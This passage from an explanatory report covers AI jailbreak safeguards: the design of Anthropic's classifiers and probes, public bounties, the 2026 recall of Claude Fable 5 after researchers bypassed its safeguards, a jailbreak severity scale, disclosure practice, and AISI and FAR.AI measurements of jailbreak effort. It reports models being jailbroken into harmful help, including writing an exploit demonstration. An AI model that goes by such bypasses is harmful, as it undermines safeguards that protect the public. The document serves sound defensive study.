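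None of the 113 reports submitted answered all ten questions in even half the detail an unguarded model gives. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers found a software fault that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. The VideoCrypt boxes that accepted clone cards had a similar problem.

The prototype was much too strict and refused about 44% of traffic on Claude's website. The researchers then trained smaller classifiers with a longer list of harmless topics and new thresholds. These blocked more than 95% of a set of machine-generated jailbreak attempts, while Claude's refusal training alone blocked 14%. The new classifiers increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%.

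The increase in refusals was about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which was not statistically significant. It also applies only to classifiers for chemical weapons. The improved method had a false positive rate of about 1.74% when used with the prototype's broader rules.

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of Claude with chemical-weapons classifiers. The challenge was to get Claude to answer eight questions. Anthropic counted 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal and another to be borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that the four needed an average of 50 hours each, with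 a minimum of 33.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though on a live service it could have investigated users who kept triggering them.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

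Further testing showed that attackers could make harmful material look innocent to a classifier that saw only one side of the conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes a replacement that also takes much less compute to run.

The researchers first replaced the separate classifiers for requests and answers with a single "exchange classifier", which scores the answer together with the request that led to it. This more than halved the rate at which red teamers found high-risk vulnerabilities, defined as jailbreaks that get the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. But the exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the two classifiers it replaced.

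A smaller classifier reduces the cost by screening every conversation first and passing only about 10% of them to the larger one. Flagging many harmless requests is acceptable at this stage because a flag leads only to a second check. With newer models and more efficient software, this two-stage system cost a little over a quarter as much as the original pair.

The last step was to replace the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the activations that Claude computes anyway while writing. If ψ is the list of activations at one token, the probe calculates

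z = w·ψ + b,

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. A higher z means that the exchange looks more harmful. For an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers put the cost at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even a small separate classifier takes about 8 billion, or some 21,000 times as many.

A probe that scores one token at a time could easily raise false alarms, so the researchers trained it on z̄, the average of its score z over 16 tokens. Harmful answers often begin harmlessly, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving those openings a low score. The researchers therefore weighted each position in proportion to exp(z̄), so that positions with low scores counted for very little and false alarms with high scores counted heavily.

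In the finished system, the probe screens everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The system then combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier.

Using the probe and the classifier together works better than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes. The table gives Cunningham and colleagues' measurements for each stage of the work.

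| System | Added computing cost (first generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Red-team queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is that the newer classifiers use less compute. If the first generation added 23.7% to the compute needed to run Claude, classifiers that add 3.5% as much would add about 0.8%, which is consistent with the roughly 1% given in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

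The same post reports that refusals of harmless queries fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, which overstates what the new design achieved. When Cunningham and colleagues measured the first generation again, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic, so the drop to 0.05% was about a third. The two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. All these percentages include requests that the classifiers were right to refuse.

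The robustness result is encouraging but is based on very few vulnerabilities. Red teamers would have found about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries at the first generation's rate, and they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The final system is probably harder to break than the first, but the counts are too small to rank it against the two intermediate ones.

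Some jailbreaks also make the model less useful to the attacker. The researchers tried two on Claude Opus 4, and its score on a graduate-level science test fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. The difference worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find other jailbreaks that weaken the model less.

### What Anthropic withheld

The two papers give the training formulas, the models the classifiers are built from, and the weights for combining the two scores in the final system. Sharma and colleagues also printed their chemical-weapons rules as an example and explained how they chose thresholds.

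Anthropic did not publish the classifiers' or probes' trained parameters, training examples, or thresholds. Sharma and colleagues say they left out some details to keep the system secure. The public version of the company's safeguards report also omits its detailed threat models and anything that might help an attacker.

Anthropic published the design of its classifiers but kept the parameters secret, as a pay-TV company might publish its scrambling system but not the contents of its smart cards. This would follow Kerckhoffs's principle if the parameters worked like a key, but they do so only in part. A classifier scores some harmful requests too low, and users can look for these by sending requests, without seeing the parameters, so keeping the parameters secret only slows the search.

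In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) accept that hiding the details of an already well-protected system may make it harder to attack, but they object to secrecy as the main protection. Anthropic's secrecy is mostly of the more defensible kind, because the company also relies on refusal training, monitoring and repairs.

### Who gained from publication

Knowing the design did not make the classifiers easy to break. Anthropic described the architecture to the testers in its first bounty, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. Participants in the public challenge could read the whole paper, and four got past the classifiers. Neither programme had a comparison group that attacked the same classifiers without knowing the design, so neither directly measured how much the information helped.

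More detailed information clearly does help testers find flaws. Anthropic gave two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), its architecture details, a list of known vulnerabilities and the classifiers' scores. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), this access let the testers find more sophisticated flaws, one of which led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of just fixing that flaw. The same information would presumably have helped a hostile team too, but much of it, including the scores, was never public.

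In February 2026, UK AISI reported the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. The attack required no knowledge of how the classifiers work, so hiding their design would not have prevented it.

Defenders also benefited from published research. Cunningham and colleagues note that their method of training the probe is closely related to one that other researchers published in 2025. Other developers can now copy the two-stage system and the probe, and know roughly how much compute both require.

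There is also a theoretical argument for openness. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, model hackers who choose which system to examine. Good hackers report the flaws they find and bad ones exploit them. Both kinds are equally skilled, but the bad ones usually gain more from a flaw. Examining an open system is free, while examining a closed one costs k. A hacker who targets a closed system can expect

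z·V·P − k,

where V is the system's value as a target, z is how much this hacker gains per unit of value, and P is the chance of finding a flaw first. Suppose k is $5,000 worth of effort. A researcher hoping for a $3,000 reward will stay away, but a criminal who expects to make $50,000 from the flaw may not. Secrecy therefore drives off more good hackers than bad ones. Park and Park prove that when there are enough hackers, bad ones are more likely to be first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one.

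Pay-TV piracy fits this model quite well, since pirates could earn far more from a broken card than a researcher could from reporting it. The classifiers fit it less well, because its proof requires that at least some good hackers can examine an open system without effort or expense, as when people find software bugs by accident. The winners of Anthropic's challenge needed at least 33 hours each, even though the design was public. The model also leaves out what happens after someone finds a flaw, including how long the repair takes. Park and Park also use "open" to describe more than a published design, since they count a system as more open if its owner welcomes outside testers and pays them.

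Publishing the method probably helped defenders more than attackers, though there is little evidence for this. Anthropic's bounties may have mattered more than its papers, because the bounties gave people who found a jailbreak a reason to report it.

### What a bounty can show

A bounty that ends without a universal jailbreak limits how easy such jailbreaks are likely to be to find. Suppose testers find them at a steady rate of r per hour. The chance of finding none in H hours is e^(−rH), which falls to 5% when r is about 3/H. The first bounty's 4,720 hours therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate higher than about one per 1,600 hours. Forty people working full-time could put in 1,600 hours in a week. For the 1,736 hours spent on the final Constitutional Classifiers++ system, the limit is about one per 580 hours.

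Even these limits apply only to attackers like the testers. Participants in the bounty for the two-stage system found no jailbreak that got every question answered, but expert red teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using substantial effort and automated tools.

The system tested may also differ from the one deployed. The prototype that survived the first bounty refused nearly half of all traffic. In May 2025, Anthropic warned in its safeguards report that the classifiers it was preparing for general use were smaller than those in the public challenge and aimed for fewer false positives, so they might be easier to break. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced another bounty that month, this one invitation-only, which soon moved on to the newly released Claude Opus 4.

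Anthropic's top reward at the time was $26,000, or $520 an hour for a jailbreak that took 50 hours to find. That attracts skilled people only as long as nobody else pays much more, so the company monitors black markets for jailbreaks.

The software developer Simon Willison had a different objection to the first bounty. Willison was disappointed that it set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because a jailbreak that answered only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues defend the focus on universal jailbreaks by arguing that an amateur would need reliable help with many steps. They illustrate this with a simple model based on their most successful tester. With an unguarded model, the amateur completes each step 95% of the time. With the classifiers, full help is available for 60% of steps and partial help, which works half the time, for the rest:

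0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%.

The chance of completing all 50 steps falls from about 8% to about 0.0002%. But if the amateur needs help with just five steps, it falls only from 77% to 27%. The calculation also leaves out the chance of recovering from a failed step by asking again. Willison's objection is therefore strongest for projects where help with a few steps is enough, and Anthropic concedes in its safeguards report that its protection is weaker for such projects.

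Bounties also help the company find flaws to repair. Anthropic tested this kind of repair by training a classifier on variations of jailbreaks from the first half of its red-teaming data and trying it on the second half. The share of successful attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation another hour or two, though deploying the new classifier could take days. Anthropic expected a more fundamental flaw to take weeks or months to fix.

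On this basis, Anthropic predicted in May 2025 that a highly effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten. Repeated bounties and monitoring can test that prediction, whereas no bounty could show that a classifier is unbreakable. The repairs also had a drawback, because the retrained classifier blocked 21.5% of the questions in a set of advanced biology problems, up from 17.9%.

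## The recall and return of Claude Fable 5 in 2026

Anthropic expected to repair its classifiers as people found ways past them, and in June 2026 it had to do so while its newest model was offline. It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, withdrew it from every user on 12 June after a US government order, and brought it back with a new classifier on 1 July.

### The launch

Anthropic had limited its previous model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers in a programme called Project Glasswing. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards before a general release. In June it released one new model in two forms. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity safeguards, and everyone else got Fable 5.

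When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request, the system fell back to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, for the answer and told the user it had done so. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic said that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions.

The safeguards had done well in testing. Participants in an outside bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. By the calculation used for the earlier bounties, that rules out a rate higher than about one per 330 hours. One of Anthropic's partners sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyberattacks, some using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test. Infosecurity Magazine's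 *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces* reported that some security experts thought the guardrails might not be enough.

A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator soon posted screenshots and claimed to have got useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives out of Fable 5. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems. Screenshots don't show how much an answer would help an attacker, so Pliny's claim remains unproven.

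### The order of 12 June

The government acted on a different finding, from researchers at Amazon. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. On 12 June, after the government learned of their report, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

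The order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so the company suspended both models for everyone. It could do this at once because both were hosted models.

Anthropic publicly argued that a narrow potential jailbreak is no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry (quoted in Ma, 2026, *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*). The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe AI, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Amazon said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

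The administration justified the order on national security grounds. It feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models and misuse them, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Bove also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Relations between the company and the administration were already poor because the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

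On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Mythos 5 came back first, presumably because the government knew who would be using it. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

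Fable 5 was recalled after three days and stayed unavailable for nineteen, much longer than the few days Anthropic had said it usually needed to retrain and deploy a classifier. But the company was also negotiating with the government, so the delay is weak evidence of how long the technical repair took.

### How serious the bypass was

The researchers used only prompts to expose a mistake in how the safeguards judged certain requests, whereas the pirates who broke Sky's cards had needed the secrets stored in the cards.

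Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in the Amazon report. Several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All of the models, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had given access only to routine defensive work, and that an attacker would have gained nothing unique to Fable 5.

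Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, went further and said it was not a jailbreak. Anthropic had privately shown her the report and asked for her opinion. She argued in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the model had done what defenders need, and that Anthropic could not remove the ability without making the model worse at repairing software. She and others in the security industry signed an open letter asking the Commerce Secretary to lift the controls and re-examine the analysis behind them.

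Moussouris had seen a similar problem in 2013, when an international export-control agreement added rules on "intrusion software" that were broad enough to cover people who report vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. She helped renegotiate those rules over several years. She also pointed out that export controls could not reach foreign and open-weight models, many of which she expected to match Fable within months.

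She believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report, so there was no second independent reading to compare with hers. Anthropic had chosen her, but she criticised the company's repair just as sharply a few weeks later.

The exploit demonstration is one reason to be a little more worried than Anthropic was. Anthropic's published rules list exploit development among the high-risk uses that Fable 5 should block, so at least one of the answers seems to have gone beyond routine defensive work, even if weaker models could have written it.

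The other is the choice of test material. According to Moussouris, the researchers used code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. Weaker models found the same flaws, so the flaws were fairly easy to find. This doesn't show whether the bypass would also have worked on a flaw that only Fable 5 could find, which is the case the government had most reason to fear.

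Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's account is correct, the department, which had issued the order, had found safeguards inadequate that its own testers thought well of.

Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, wrote on X that the order might also lead developers to keep more models in-house and make them less willing to discuss possible vulnerabilities with the government.

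### The new classifier

Anthropic trained a classifier to recognise the behaviour described in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and that answers in the remaining cases may contain some information but not enough detail to help an attacker.

This figure covers one technique as one group of researchers described it, and Anthropic gave no figure for variations on it. A 1% failure rate could also matter to someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

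1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

In practice the attempts would not be independent, and 99 blocked requests from one account would give Anthropic's monitoring plenty to notice.

The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests, which Anthropic acknowledged would happen during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris replied in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that this is the work defenders do every day. Most organisations would never qualify for Mythos 5, she wrote, so those that most needed help would get the weaker model, while attackers could carry on with other systems.

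Some users thought that Fable 5 had become less intelligent. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) writes that an outside benchmarking company took only a day to find that the model was unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Paddo calls this a quiet handover, though Anthropic had said it would notify users whenever it happened.

### How the safety margin works

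These false positives were partly deliberate, because Anthropic had given Fable 5 such a large safety margin. A simplified model of the margin uses the danger score s(x) and blocking threshold t introduced earlier. Suppose every request that Anthropic really needs to block scores at least h. It could set t equal to h, but then a user who disguised a harmful request well enough to lower its score slightly would get through. With a margin of m, it sets

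t = h − m.

A jailbreak now has to lower the score by more than m to get any of these requests through. If h is 0.6 and m is 0.2, the classifier blocks everything that scores 0.4 or more. A harmful request that would score 0.6 stays blocked even if a jailbreak lowers its score to 0.45. The classifier also blocks a harmless request that scores 0.5.

Anthropic classed all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June, including Amazon's, as minor ones that got no further than the margin.

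The margin is less painful for users when a blocked query falls back to another model than when it is refused outright. Fallbacks occurred in under 5% of sessions on average, but they affected some users far more than others. Someone drafting letters might never see one, while a biologist would see one almost every time, because Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology queries blocked.

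### Narrowing the margin

Anthropic defended the biology block in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, saying that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months. Its tests had shown that Fable 5 could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, and harmful biology can look much like medicine. Making a live vaccine, for example, means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom.

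The August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. With advice from inside and outside experts, the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could now help users with laboratory results, symptoms and biology lessons. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

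Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research, but did not say how often it missed such research. Without that number, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from a better classifier and how much from accepting more risk.

Anthropic loosened its cybersecurity rules with Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Its *System Card* (2026), the safety report on the model, says that Fable 5.1 lets every user look for vulnerabilities in source code. Fewer than twelve weeks earlier, the government had restricted Fable 5 after Amazon researchers used a bypass to get it to identify vulnerabilities. Anthropic now allowed most of what the researchers had needed the bypass to obtain, as Moussouris had argued it should, but it still did not allow users to write exploits with the model.

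According to the same report, Fable 5.1 has a wider safety margin than Fable 5 because it is better at cyberattacks, but it produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch. Both can be true if the new classifier separates harmless from harmful requests more accurately. MacRumors (2026) and ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* both report Anthropic's figure of around 60% for the reduction among users of Claude Code, its programming tool. Fable 5.1's safeguards still triggered more often than those on Opus 5. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak.

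The release also showed how much the safeguards still reduced performance. Anthropic listed Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in one table of test results, and since they are the same model, any real difference between them comes from the safeguards. As paddo points out, Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of practical computer tasks, because the cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. This gap measures the burden on programmers more fairly than the share of sessions with a fallback, because it shows how much work went wrong as a result.

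Anthropic has also reduced the burden by checking the credentials of users who apply for Mythos. The Life Sciences Verification Program gave approved researchers access to Mythos 5.1's biology abilities, and Anthropic planned a similar programme for cybersecurity. By the release of version 5.2 on 9 November, both programmes were running and had recently been expanded, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). They help professionals who can get approval, but organisations that can't get it still have to use Fable.

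### A scale for jailbreaks

In June, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It has five bands: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each band is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it.

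The assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | What gives a low score | What gives a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools or weaker models can do the same | The output is at expert level, or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many different targets or tasks it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
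| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

The sum of the four scores determines a provisional band. Assessors can raise the band if the total seems to understate the danger, for instance because no quick repair exists, but they can't lower it. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops there and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

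Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a very serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find Log4Shell before any other tool could, the capability gain would be well above zero, so the assessor would go on to score the other three axes and add them up. A technique that worked only on this flaw would score zero for breadth, but the assessor could still raise the final band because a new critical flaw in widely used software is one of the listed reasons for doing so.

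Now suppose someone jailbreaks a model today and gets the same answer. The attacker gains no capability this time, because every vulnerability scanner already detects Log4Shell. The jailbreak is therefore CJS-0, no matter how easy it is or how many people know about it.

If Anthropic's tests of weaker models were right, the Amazon bypass would probably be rated CJS-0 too. That rating wouldn't independently support the company's view, because Anthropic drafted the scale after the order and based it on the comparison it had already used to defend itself. The rating would also depend on whether the assessor scored only the flaws in the report or tried the bypass on harder ones.

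Measuring jailbreaks against existing tools is a sensible way to decide which to repair first. But as other models improve, including open-weight ones that nobody can recall, the same jailbreak gets a lower score even though attackers can do just as much damage. A low score therefore means that a repair would make little difference, though the model's help may still be harmful.

### Who can report a jailbreak, and to whom

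The severity scale is only useful if researchers can report what they find. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a public channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of the model. Anthropic doesn't pay for reports, but anyone can submit one without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers can publish their findings once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and they can tell other companies whose models have the same weakness.

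In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) praise this channel and argue that it is a rare exception. Rich Barton-Cooper works at MATS, a research training programme, and has reported jailbreaks himself. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many leading developers.

They complain first that most companies offer nowhere to report a jailbreak. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Google directs people to the feedback buttons in its products, which let users mark an answer as unsafe but not explain the method that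 produced it.

Google's reason is that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic's experience partly supports both sides. It could quickly retrain a classifier against known jailbreaks but expected deeper flaws to take much longer to fix, though even slow repairs can't start until someone reads the report.

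Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits is another reason a company may prefer not to answer a warning about its model. Recording the warning creates evidence that a plaintiff could later use to show negligence.

Their second complaint is about confidentiality. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid them to disclose any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", without its express consent. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may be barred from warning the other companies or a government.

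The dispute is about whether researchers can publish a jailbreak after the company has fixed it. Nobody involved wants a working weapons jailbreak published before then. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think permanent silence protects companies' reputations more than it protects the public. They point to the older custom in computer security, where researchers usually kept quiet for a few months and then published. Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, also objects to making people sign agreements to stay silent in order to report a flaw.

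They attribute the difference between Anthropic's open cybersecurity channel and its closed weapons programme to outside pressure, since the company badly needed to show the government a credible process after June. That is plausible, but the two subjects also carry different risks. A company can patch a software flaw that a jailbreak has revealed, whereas instructions for making a weapon stay dangerous even after the model is repaired. This is a good reason to keep those instructions secret permanently, but a weaker reason to hide that the jailbreak existed or how long the repair took.

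The third complaint is that companies grade the reports themselves, often by rules researchers can't see. A company that advertises how well its model withstood testing has an incentive to call a jailbreak minor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the new severity scale partly because its criteria are public, and they want other developers to help extend it beyond cybersecurity.

They ask companies to make four changes now:

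- limit confidentiality to harmful answers and full prompts, so that researchers can describe their work in general terms after a repair and can warn governments and other affected companies;
- publish the grading rules, ideally with an independent expert to hear appeals;
- accept reports all year and on every serious kind of harm;
- share data on jailbreaks and repairs with one another regularly.

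In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports and grade them by a common standard. It would notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, allow limited time for repairs, and then help the researcher publish. The companies would fund the rewards. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks it received and how long each model took to fix, so outsiders could check claims that now come mainly from the developers.

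The precedent for such a clearinghouse is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled software vulnerabilities in much the same way since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into the centre's existing process. The centre can't make a company respond, and a clearinghouse would have the same weakness unless developers agreed to its deadlines or a law imposed them.

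A complaint from December 2026 shows why the public figures would be useful. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report, describes a researcher who says that Anthropic marked a jailbreak of Claude as resolved, that it still works, and that the company did not answer further messages about it. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) confirms that someone reported a jailbreak of the same name, affecting several AI services, in April 2025. That was twenty months before the complaint, so it can't confirm that the jailbreak still works, and for now there is only the researcher's word for that.

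## How hard current safeguards are to bypass

By mid-2026, AI companies and their testers had a routine that Sky's engineers would have recognised. Testers found a jailbreak, the company repaired its safeguards, and testers found another. The work needed to find each jailbreak is a better measure of whether safeguards are improving than the number of rounds, because one jailbreak may take ten minutes to find and the next several weeks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the non-profit FAR.AI, both independent of the companies, have tried to estimate this work.

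### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI has tested more than 30 advanced models since November 2023 and summarised the results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. By then, its testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards they attacked. With these jailbreaks, the models answered forbidden requests almost as accurately as similarly capable models with no safeguards.

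AISI compared the safeguards of two leading AI systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to break the first, with a weakness that was already public. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

This comparison covers only two systems, which AISI does not name, so it may not show how fast safeguards improve in general. The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the change as one "between model generations", which suggests successive models from one company. AISI calls them only "two leading systems". If they came from different companies, part of the gap may reflect how much each company spent on safeguards. AISI found large gaps of that kind even between models released at about the same time.

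Seven hours is also less than a working day for someone with the right skills, though AISI expects a novice would need far longer. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that the test measured whether the model complied, and that a compliant answer may still be wrong or too technical for a novice to use.

Biology was one of the best-defended subjects. AISI often found it much easier to get models to help with other kinds of misuse, and some models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak. Companies often build a monitor for one subject, which doesn't protect the others. They can also block requests more freely in subjects with few harmless uses.

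Safeguards don't automatically improve as models become more capable. AISI compared models' scores on a hard science test with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition. The test scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI concluded that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much work the company puts into them.

AISI doesn't expect safeguards to prevent all misuse. Building a model with a given ability gets cheaper every year, so someone will eventually offer the same ability without good protection. Strong safeguards on the leading models can delay this, and AISI calls the delay an "adaptation buffer". It gives defenders time to prepare, for instance by using the new models themselves.

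### AISI's results in 2026

AISI had not published a second trends report by late November 2026, and its results on individual systems don't show a steady rise in the expert hours needed to bypass safeguards. The automated attack on Constitutional Classifiers that AISI announced in February also makes expert hours a less reliable measure, because an attacker with such a tool can replace some of the expert's time with computing.

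That spring, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. It also worked when the model acted as an agent over several turns.

OpenAI prepared its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, more thoroughly. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company searched automatically for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on one A100, a standard AI chip. The best attack initially got the model to complete 10% of the tasks in CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity exercises, but none after repairs. Four private organisations also began testing on 3 June, and OpenAI dealt with everything they found before the launch on 9 July.

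AISI still found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its own testing, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks such as discovering vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and they seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected to find similar ones.

The testers had help that a criminal would lack. OpenAI let them read its safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, and showed them the classifiers' verdicts as they worked. "Within hours" is therefore probably too short an estimate for an outsider. It also can't be compared directly with the seven hours for biology, because cybersecurity seems harder to guard. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, OpenAI's monitors caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones.

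### FAR.AI's leaderboard

AISI rarely names the models it compares, but FAR.AI ran the same attacks on leading models from four companies in June and July 2026 and published the results by name. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the test. The team prepared 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. It then combined known jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, into 1,500 attacks. Software assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced red teamer designed the other 500.

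Trying every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team narrowed the field in three stages:

1. Each attack faced eight requests from a domain and advanced if it worked on at least half.
2. The survivors faced 24 new requests, with the same pass mark.
3. Those that passed again faced all 72 requests in the domain.

FAR.AI called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests (54 of 72) in any one domain.

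| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-designed attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

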